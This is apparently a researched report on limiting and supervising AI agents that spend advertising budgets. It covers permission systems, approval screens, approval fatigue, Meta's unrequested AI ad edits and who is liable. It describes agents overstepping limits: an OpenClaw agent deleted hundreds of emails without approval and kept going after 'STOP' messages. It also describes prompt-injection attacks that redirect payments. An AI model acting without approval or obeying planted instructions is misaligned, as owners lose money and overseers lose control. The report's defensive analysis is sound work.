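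Two agents can also exceed the ceiling by making requests at the same time. Suppose the budgets have risen to $1,100, and the agents request increases of $80 and $60. Either increase alone would keep the total under $1,200, but both would raise it to $1,240. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the program check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in a single step, so that the check on the second request accounts for the first. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, applies this to daily, weekly and monthly totals, and counts reserved amounts as already spent.

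The program, not the agent, should hold the account's access token, as Improvado advises for keys. The owner still needs an account-wide spending cap, since platforms can spend more than a daily budget.

### Permissions on resources and rules about sources

Two research systems from 2026 offer other ways of writing such policies. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) arranges the things an agent might use in a hierarchy and attaches permissions to them. In the paper's demonstration, an agent with permission to read a calendar for June 2026 couldn't read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but couldn't book one until the user gave permission for that flight. The owner of an ad account could similarly let an agent read every campaign but change only the Sofas campaign.

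AC4A works for agents that call an API or operate a website through a browser. On a website, it covers the parts of the page the agent isn't permitted to use. This would be useful on an ad platform whose official server is read-only, because an owner might let an agent work through the website instead. But someone has to list which parts of each page need protection, and the list can stop working when the platform redesigns the page.

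Amounts are harder to control. Sharma and Grossman say that a rule such as "checkout only under $200" would require treating cheap and expensive checkouts as separate things, and they plan to add conditions later. The shop's 20 percent rule would be harder still, because it depends on the budget at midnight. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent given access to fix one campaign could still use that access a month later.

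The other system, SEAgent, tracks where an agent's information came from. Ji, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). It is based on mandatory access control, a method from operating systems in which a central policy governs every program. SEAgent labels each tool, database and agent with attributes such as whether its content is trustworthy and how much harm it could do, and records how information moves between them during a request. Its rules can then block a path, for instance from any untrusted source to any tool that makes sensitive changes.

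The shop could use such a rule to stop an agent from changing budgets after it has read comments from strangers. AC4A can't express this rule, because its permissions don't depend on what the agent has read. SEAgent can also check the text of a call, such as a campaign's name. But it clears its record after each request, so keeping a running total for the day would require extending it.

| | AC4A | SEAgent |
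|---|---|---|
| Only named campaigns | Yes | Yes |
| At most 20 percent change a day | Not directly | Not directly |
| No budget changes after reading strangers' comments | No | Yes |
| API call that no permission or rule covers | Refused | Allowed |
| Cost in completed work | Not measured | 68.3% of tool calls correct, against 73.0% without it |

SEAgent blocked every attack in two standard tests. In one of them, 39 percent of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. The drop of 4.7 percentage points in correct tool calls comes from a separate test of ordinary tasks. That test included SEAgent's memory system, which chooses what the agent remembers from earlier requests, so the security rules may not explain the whole drop. Without the memory system, SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent on some tasks and worse on others. It raised only two false alarms, both because the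 agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labeled as untrusted, before making a change.

Ji and colleagues also report that groups of agents reached more of their goals with SEAgent than without it. They ran that test without enforcing any security rules, so it doesn't measure how much enforcing them would hinder the agents.

An advertising agent would probably lose more work than these tests suggest. The shop's agent starts each morning by reading untrusted input, so a strict rule would block every budget change for the rest of that request. The shop could avoid this with its separate reader and writer agents, but would have to label the reader's checked forms as trusted.

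*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a simpler kind of memory. The program records the kinds of action an agent has taken in a session and refuses forbidden combinations, such as reading a customer list and then publishing an ad. This works only if the operator has listed every dangerous combination and the program handles one action at a time.

### Whether fixed rules can judge intent

The main objection to all these checks is that the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user wanted. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can send money. A transfer may be a proper refund if the user asked for refunds, but it is theft if the user only asked for an inbox summary. A fixed policy has to allow the transfer in both cases or forbid it in both.

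One response is to write a new policy for each request. In *Sapien*, a model turns the user's request into a policy, and the system enforces that policy on the agent's tool calls. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model answers a few set questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the recipient, and the system applies fixed rules to the answers to determine how to handle the call. If the user asked the agent to pay Bob and a planted instruction tells it to pay Eve, the system refuses the payment to Eve and still allows the one to Bob.

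Both systems let a model influence the decision, which Mellafe Zuvic rules out. *Trident* (2026) offers a reasonable compromise. A model writes rules for the task, but each call must also pass a root policy, so the model's rules can only narrow what the agent may do. If a call passes the root policy but fails the task's rules, the system prompts the user. For the furniture shop, the five rules would be the root policy, and a request to "check the Beds campaign" could produce a stricter policy that allows no changes.

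Leaving the whole judgement to models would be a mistake. *SudoBench* (2026) tested models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. When the models received information about who had authorised what, they refused 86 percent of the unauthorised requests, up from 40 percent without it. But they completed only about 61 to 63 percent of the authorised requests, with or without this information. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer the newest, so current models may do better.

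Judging intent also wouldn't have saved the sofa campaign, because the owner asked the agent to reduce wasted spending, and cutting a campaign that seems to sell nothing fits that request. The agent misunderstood the figures. A fixed rule could help by making the program that supplies the agent's data leave out clicks less than two weeks old. The agent would then react more slowly to real problems, but it would no longer judge sofa ads before most customers had decided whether to buy.

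## Human approval: what people do when an agent asks

A business can have a person approve a change first when no fixed rule can determine whether it is sensible. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It deleted hundreds of emails without asking.

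The same approach had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. Over three minutes she sent four messages, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept deleting emails until she ran to her computer and shut the program down.

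The agent then apologised and saved a rule to its memory that it must get explicit approval in future. That rule is another instruction to the model, so it could fail as the first one did. If the software had held each deletion until Yue pressed a button, the lost instruction wouldn't have mattered.

The owner of an ad account can test whether anything outside the model enforces her approval requirement. She could tell the agent to raise the budget of a paused campaign by one dollar without checking with her. If the change goes through, nothing outside the model was enforcing the requirement. She also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on it obeying a message, such as revoking its access token from her phone.

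### How often people say yes

An enforced approval still depends on the person who gives it. Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which until August 2026 asked by default before running a command or changing a file. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

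| What Anthropic measured | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users accepted | 93% in March, 97% in August | Not stated |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | Not stated |
| Dangerous commands that paid testers refused | 13.6% | 1,053 testers, one command each |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 |
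| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Claude Code sessions |
| Actions that appeared irreversible | 0.8% | 998,481 tool calls by many customers' agents |

Careful users could also produce the 97 percent approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would accept 97 of every hundred requests if three were bad. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of carelessness, because Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would.

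Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check by another model, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the check did worse in its March figures, missing 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

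Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. That can be sensible for slow work, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

Others turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed too little for anyone to judge the action. For example, one routine-looking command ran whatever code a file contained. Some reports involved both problems.

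Repeated approval is also poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An agency therefore shouldn't widen an agent's permissions just because its staff approved the last hundred requests.

### What coding data can show about ad buying

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can run new code to see whether it works and restore the old version if it doesn't. An ad buyer can't test a budget cut this way, and the furniture shop's sofa sales come a week or two after the clicks. Approval fatigue probably carries over to ad buying, since it comes from answering many similar prompts. The habit of watching the agent and interrupting it may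 not carry over, because a bad campaign change can look fine for days.

The 0.8 percent figure transfers even less well. Claude classified each tool call in isolation, and a budget increase looks reversible even though the money is gone once the ads have run. In the same sample, an estimated 73 percent of calls involved a person in some way, but Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

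*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment closer to an advertiser's situation. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private information. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action let through about 40 percent of those seven.

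A second group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and let through about 60 percent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The furniture shop's owner would do better to choose "never" wherever she can, such as for adding users or payment methods.

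For a third group, a model reviewed the actions and let through about 46 percent of the overreaching ones, so it did no better than people. The model did better than people in Anthropic's test, probably because that test used obviously dangerous commands, whereas Yan used ordinary actions that nobody had asked for. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire most people. An agent's mistaken budget change looks more like one of Yan's actions, so an advertiser shouldn't expect an automated reviewer to catch 89 percent of such mistakes.

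### Forms of approval

| Form | What the person approves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | Each tool call | People tire and click through |
| Per plan | A list of intended changes | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Above a threshold | Only large or hard-to-undo changes | Small changes add up unseen |
| By a second person | A request that somebody else has made | Both people may click through |
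| Inactive draft | A finished campaign, before it goes live | Changes to running campaigns bypass it |

Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts, which suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Part of the gap must come from people rejecting plans because they prefer another approach. Approving a plan protects the account only if a program then checks each tool call against the approved plan. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for three budget cuts and then make a fourth.

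Google requires a second person to approve some changes of account control, but two tired people can still let most dangerous requests through. If each refuses 13.6 percent of them, independently of the other, together they stop 1 − 0.864² = 25 percent. Second approval works better against a stolen login, because the thief makes the request and an honest colleague can question it.

Despins describes an Amazon tool that drafts a whole product campaign from one prompt, including its ad groups and ads, and leaves a "ready-to-launch campaign that only needs review and approval". The reviewer can judge the finished campaign in one sitting instead of approving each step separately. But the announcement doesn't explain what would stop an agent from launching the draft itself.

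Amazon makes a firmer promise about its own assistant, Ads Agent, which sets up campaigns from an uploaded media plan. Amazon Ads' *unBoxed 2025* (2025) says these campaigns launch only after the user has reviewed and approved them, and Amazon Ads' *Ads Agent* extends the review to other changes. Amazon builds Ads Agent, so it can make the agent wait for approval. Whether an outside agent waits may depend on the application the advertiser uses.

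In a weaker arrangement, the agent acts unless somebody objects in time. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) cites an OECD scale that places this between waiting for approval and acting alone. This arrangement could suit a budget cut that takes effect the next morning, but not a change made on Friday evening, when nobody is likely to see the notice.

### Whether the software waits

Elizabeth Harden, an executive at the media-buying business of the advertising group WPP, said on a panel that humans should be in the loop for every task. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) doesn't doubt her sincerity but asks whether a campaign can go live before the human approves it. Brinsa writes that the human is in the loop "the way a passenger is in the car" if the campaign can launch before approval.

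Brinsa is right that clients should check, and they can do this by asking the agency to show what happens when an agent tries to launch a campaign that nobody has approved. The agency should then raise the budget of an approved campaign before launch, to see whether the software requires a new approval. If it doesn't, an agent could get approval for 500 dollars a day and launch at 5,000.

Digiday's *‘Humans at the helm, agents in the loop’* reported in June 2026 that WPP's agent for buying video ads needs human sign-off for financial commitments and campaign activation. Lauren Wetzel, a WPP executive, said the company would change the thresholds for sign-off as testing showed whether people or agents made better decisions at each point. That is reasonable, but a client who agreed to the June rules should ask to be told about every change, because an approval required this year may not be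 required next year.

Harden also described a second agent that handles governance before a person gives final approval. Brinsa objects that two agents can agree because both have misread the objective. The second agent could still catch simple slips such as a wrong date, but a fixed program would usually catch them more reliably.

Sellers of marketing software disagree on whether a person must approve an agent's work. Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, reports that the marketing company Klaviyo includes human approval in its definition of agentic marketing, while Amazon's guide to the subject leaves it out. Amazon's assistant does wait for approval, so a buyer learns more from testing a product than from reading its seller's definition.

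### What an approval screen must show

Suppose a business asks an agent to send only summary totals to its auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only that request will probably accept it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on requests like this. Eighty volunteers, 20 per screen, each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

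| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

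Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The drop from 32.5 percent on the third screen to 24.2 percent on the fourth may be chance, although the fourth was also quicker to use. The better screens also made people refuse a few more legitimate requests. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, the third and fourth screens did equally badly, with people approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each.

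For an ad account, these results and the complaints about uninformative prompts suggest that the screen should show:

1. the owner's original request, word for word;
2. the exact change, including the account, the campaign, and the old and new values;
3. its effect in dollars a day, added to the agent's other changes since the last review;
4. whether the owner can undo it, and what she would lose in the meantime;
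5. the figures behind it, with their dates and any known gaps.

A program should take these facts from the tool call and the account's records. If the agent writes the approval screen, it will probably repeat its mistake there. For the sofa campaign, the program could show that the agent's figures cover only seven days, which would give the owner a reason to refuse the pause.

### Forty clients and 600 changes a day

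Good approval screens take time to read. Suppose an agency has 40 clients and its agents propose 15 changes a day for each, or 600 in total. People took 33.2 seconds per request with the best screen, so one person would need about five and a half hours a day to review them all. The barest screen would cut that to 2.7 hours, but people using it approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

Claude Code reduces the number of reviews by sorting actions. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review, since a programmer can restore the old versions. It checks most other actions. The agency could sort its changes by amount and by how easily it can undo them.

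| Kind of change | Number a day | Review time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, moves less than $50 a day | 480 | None | None |
| Easy to undo, moves $50 or more a day | 90 | 40 seconds | 1 hour |
| Hard to undo, any amount | 30 | 2 minutes | 1 hour |

The review now takes two hours, and people spend more time than before on each change they review. Large cuts in spending have to go to review, just as large increases do. The sofa campaign spends about 430 dollars a day, so a person would review a request to pause it.

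But Anthropic's testers refused only 5 percent of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and 120 separate prompts are still far more than that. The agency could combine changes, three per client on average, into one daily plan for each client. A reviewer would then make 40 decisions of about three minutes each, and could see how a client's changes fit together.

No one reviews the other 480 changes, 12 for each client. If each raised a daily budget by just under 50 dollars, together they would add almost 600 dollars a day for each client and almost 24,000 dollars a day across the agency. A program outside the model should keep a running total for each client and send further changes to review once the unreviewed increases reach, say, 100 dollars a day. This limits unreviewed increases across the agency to 4,000 dollars a day, as long as the program doesn't reset the totals each day.

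Some harmful changes involve little money. An agent might pause a $40 campaign that brings a client most of its new customers. Adding a label costs nothing, but other software may act on the label. The agency should put such changes on the review list whatever the amount.

If one change in a hundred is wrong, the agents make six errors a day. A tired person who reviews all 600 changes and catches 5 percent of the errors would find only one every three days or so. With sorting, about five of the six errors are in changes the reviewer never sees, but about one a day reaches the reviewer, and it is usually among the more expensive ones. If the reviewer catches three-quarters of those, as people did with the best screen, the agency finds more errors in less than half the time. The rates come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

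The agency could use some of the time it saves to check a random 24 of the unseen changes each day, which takes 12 minutes at 30 seconds each. If about five of the 480 are wrong, the sample has roughly a 22 percent chance of including at least one on a given day, and about 70 percent over a five-day week. A reviewer who finds one can look for the same error in the other clients' accounts.

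## Meta's AI ad edits and who answers for an unapproved change

An account owner can approve only the changes she is shown. In 2026, several advertisers complained that Meta's own AI tools had added discounts, links, translations or pictures to their ads without asking. Restricting outside agents doesn't stop Meta's tools, which don't need an access token because Meta runs the ad accounts.

### What Meta's tools changed

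Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts* that Meta's tools took offers from a shop's website and showed them in its Facebook and Instagram ads without the shop's approval. Bram Van der Hallen, a digital marketing adviser, discovered the problem. It could happen when a shop copied an ad on which it had turned promotions off, because a second setting in Commerce Manager, where businesses manage their catalogs, still allowed Meta to show any offers it detected. An advertiser who checked only the original ad would have thought the feature was off. Van der Hallen says that changing the second setting solves the problem. Hutchinson gives no figures for how many shops were affected or what it cost them.

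*Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) cites an Adweek report that the bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had opted the company into a generative AI feature. The ad agency Exverus told Adweek that Meta's tools had translated text, added links and generated images from brands' own photos, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. The agency pulled live ads to remove the changes.

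The clothing brand True Classic aims its ads at men aged 30 to 45. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report, Meta replaced the brand's best-performing ad with a generated picture of a cheerful grandmother in an armchair. The ad ran for several days before customers alerted the company. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* describes a less serious case, in which Meta suggested pictures that turned a pajama dress into a shirt and pants. The brand could reject these suggestions.

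Meta's spokesperson Simone Levien told Marketing Brew (2026) in April that advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing in their account settings and are "always in control". She would not publicly discuss the individual cases. Her assurance holds only if the settings stay as the advertiser left them, but The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* reports that several agencies described a bug that switched AI settings back on. Even if millions of advertisers find the tools valuable, as Meta says, that doesn't help a brand whose best ad has disappeared.

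An advertiser can have a separate program compare its live ads with the approved versions every morning. The program might miss variations that Meta generates only when it shows the ad, so a person should also look at the previews and read customers' comments.

### What an unapproved discount costs

Suppose the furniture shop offers interior designers 20 percent off and describes the offer on its website. Meta's tool adds "20% off" to a sofa ad that anyone can see, and the shop's checkout gives the discount to anyone who asks. Each sofa costs the shop $600.

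| One weekend | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sofas sold | 25 | 30 |
| Price | $1,000 | $800 |
| Margin on each sofa | $400 | $200 |
| Total margin, before advertising | $10,000 | $6,000 |

The ad sold five more sofas, but the shop made $4,000 less. If the ad cost $1,000 that weekend, the discount cost four times as much as wasting the entire ad budget. A spending cap or an alert on the rate of spending wouldn't have helped, because the ad spending was normal.

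The shop can calculate how many extra sales it would need to break even:

extra sales needed = discount ÷ (margin − discount) = 0.20 ÷ (0.40 − 0.20) = 100%

It would have to sell 50 sofas instead of 25. With a 10 percent discount it would need only a third more sales, but with a discount of 40 percent or more, no number of sales would be enough.

Removing the offer may not end the cost, since people who saw it could come back a week or two later and expect the lower price. Courts don't usually treat an ad as a binding offer, so the shop could often refuse. But advertising a price it won't honour may break consumer protection law. A more reliable safeguard is a checkout that gives the discount only to registered designers, regardless of the ad's wording.

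In regulated industries, a small edit can make an ad unlawful. If the furniture shop sells on credit in the United States and its ad mentions a payment of $49 a month, federal rules generally require the ad to give the annual percentage rate and repayment terms too. An AI tool that copied only the $49 from the shop's website into the ad could cause the shop to break those rules. American brokerage firms must have a qualified supervisor approve most ads aimed at the public before they run. A translation added afterwards hasn't had that approval, even if it is accurate.

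Meta's policies leave this risk with the advertiser. *Advertiser Liability for Local Law Compliance*, from ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms, summarises them as making the advertiser, not Meta, legally responsible in every country where its ads appear. According to ConductAtlas, businesses also promise in Meta's Commercial Terms that their use of its products complies with all applicable laws. A contract between Meta and an advertiser doesn't bind regulators, who could still investigate Meta.

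### The terms that Meta paused

Meta planned to introduce new Commercial Terms, including a section on "AI Features", on 30 October 2026, but they never took effect. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta postponed them to 20 November, then paused them indefinitely on 5 November and took down the preview. The older terms still apply.

The preview is gone, so the best available account of the AI section is Adweek's, summarised in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). Advertisers would have been "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features created or changed, including features Meta itself switched on. They would have accepted this responsibility just by continuing to use Meta's products for business.

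Advertisers already had some responsibility for AI output. Adweek quotes earlier wording under which they "may choose to use" Meta's AI tools and are responsible for what they do with the results. Bookshop.org says it never made that choice, so an advertiser in its position has a better argument under the older terms than under the new ones. However, Adweek doesn't identify the document it quotes, and the wording isn't in the current Commercial Terms, which date from March 2024.

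An advertiser with a good argument might still not recover much money. According to Rijo, Meta already limits its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the advertiser paid over the previous 12 months. For a shop that spends $150,000 a year on ads, that limit is far above the $4,000 loss in the example, but the shop would first have to show that Meta was liable. Advertisers also agree to cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over their ads.

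Most of the opposition to the new terms concerned a separate clause that would have let Meta copy content from businesses' websites, so Meta could satisfy publishers and still bring back the AI section. Reuters' *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers’ concerns* (2026) reports that Meta promised to consult industry groups before making policy changes. Britain's competition authority is investigating whether Meta abused a dominant position by "imposing exploitative terms on publishers and advertisers".

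The pause probably hasn't stopped Meta's tools from finding offers on advertisers' websites. Kubicki's *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (2026) notes that Meta's August 2025 advertising terms already let it crawl advertisers' domains.

The passages Adweek quotes cover Meta's own AI features and don't mention outside agents. Meta has little need for a clause about outside agents, because their requests carry the account holder's token and Meta can treat them as the account holder's decisions. A company that builds an agent also can't use its terms of service to shift responsibility to Meta, because Meta rejects any terms attached to a developer's app.

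### Google's support form and the platforms' case

Google also makes advertisers responsible for changes by its support staff, but it asks for permission first. Since about the start of 2026, advertisers who contact Google Ads support have had to tick a box that lets a specialist change their account. Google says that it doesn't guarantee the results and that the advertiser is responsible for any effect on performance and spending. An advertiser with an urgent problem can hardly refuse, so she should write down her settings first in case Google's change history omits the specialist's edits.

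The platforms have a reasonable case for holding account owners responsible. The owner chose the agent, gave it access and knows what her products should cost, whereas the platform can't tell a mistaken budget from an intended one. If platforms gave refunds for every change an advertiser regretted, some advertisers would take risks with their campaigns and blame an agent whenever they lost money.

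This case is much weaker when the platform makes the change. Meta designs its ad tools, while an advertiser can only adjust the settings Meta offers. Meta also knows how to restrain an AI agent. Rijo describes how, after an internal agent began inventing things, Meta's engineers divided its work among 14 narrower agents directed by an ordinary program and kept language-model reasoning in only one of seven steps. It would be fairer for Meta to bear the loss when its tools make a change that the advertiser had turned off.

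### When the business's own agent makes the change

An agent can make a change that its permissions allow but its owner doesn't want. The platform will then expect payment for the ads it ran. In 2023, by contrast, Meta gave partial refunds for a fault in its own software.

| Who made the change | Who normally pays first | Who might repay the money |
|---|---|---|
| The business's own agent | The business | The agent's supplier, within the limits of its contract |
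| An agency's agent | Whoever the platform bills | The agency, if it broke its contract or was careless |
| The platform's AI tool | The business | The platform, up to its liability limit |
| A thief with a stolen token | The business | The platform, the card issuer or the bank |

A client's most useful protection is usually its contract with the agency. The contract can specify which changes an AI agent may make, which amounts need a person's approval, and who pays if the agent exceeds those limits. Without those terms, the client may have to prove that the agency was careless to trust the agent, and courts have given little guidance on that. The client should also check the agency's liability limit, because an agency that charges $3,000 a month and limits its liability to three months' fees would owe at most $9,000 for a $40,000 overspend.

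Businesses have weaker banking protections than consumers in the United States, where the federal limits on losses from unauthorised electronic transfers cover only consumer accounts. Under the rules of the national bank transfer network, a consumer's bank generally has 60 days to return an unauthorised debit, but a business's bank has only two banking days. A shop that pays for ads from its bank account and checks its statement once a month could easily miss that deadline.

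Credit cards are safer because the $50 federal limit on losses from unauthorised use also applies to business cards, although a company with ten or more employee cards from the same issuer can agree to waive it. The federal right to dispute billing errors generally applies only to consumer credit, so a business has to rely more on its card agreement and the card network's rules.

None of these protections is likely to help much with an agent's mistake. Under the federal card rules, a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The owner gave her agent access to the account, and the ads ran. Lawmakers wrote these rules for people, so it is unsettled whether an agent acts without authority when it ignores an explicit limit, as Improvado's agent did.

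Businesses have little legal reason to expect that they can blame their own software. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount fare, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision was in a small claims case and doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a misled customer, not a misspent budget. But if the furniture shop's own agent promised a customer 20 percent off, the customer could make a claim similar to Moffatt's.

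European law won't fill the gap soon. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals, not businesses.

### What a signed record can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents published in September 2025, gives the parties to a dispute better evidence. It relies on "mandates", digitally signed records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A user who will be away at the time of purchase can sign an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a price limit. If she is present, she can sign a cart mandate for the exact items and total. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved.

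Suppose the furniture shop's owner signs a mandate for up to $2,000 of clicks from one website. If the agent spends $2,500, the record proves that it went over her limit. But whether the agent's supplier, the website or the payment company should repay the extra $500 depends on their contracts, the card network's rules and the law.

If the agent spends $1,900 and half the clicks come from bots, the record proves only that the purchase was within her limit. She would need other evidence to show that the website cheated her. Her signature also doesn't clarify a vague instruction, so a signed request to "reduce wasted spend" wouldn't settle whether she had authorised the agent to stop the sofa campaign.

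The protocol covers purchases, so it wouldn't normally apply when an agent changes a budget and the ad platform charges a stored card as usual. An agency could borrow the idea by asking each client to use a key that the agency's agent can't access to sign a record of the campaign, the old and new budgets, and the approval's expiry date.
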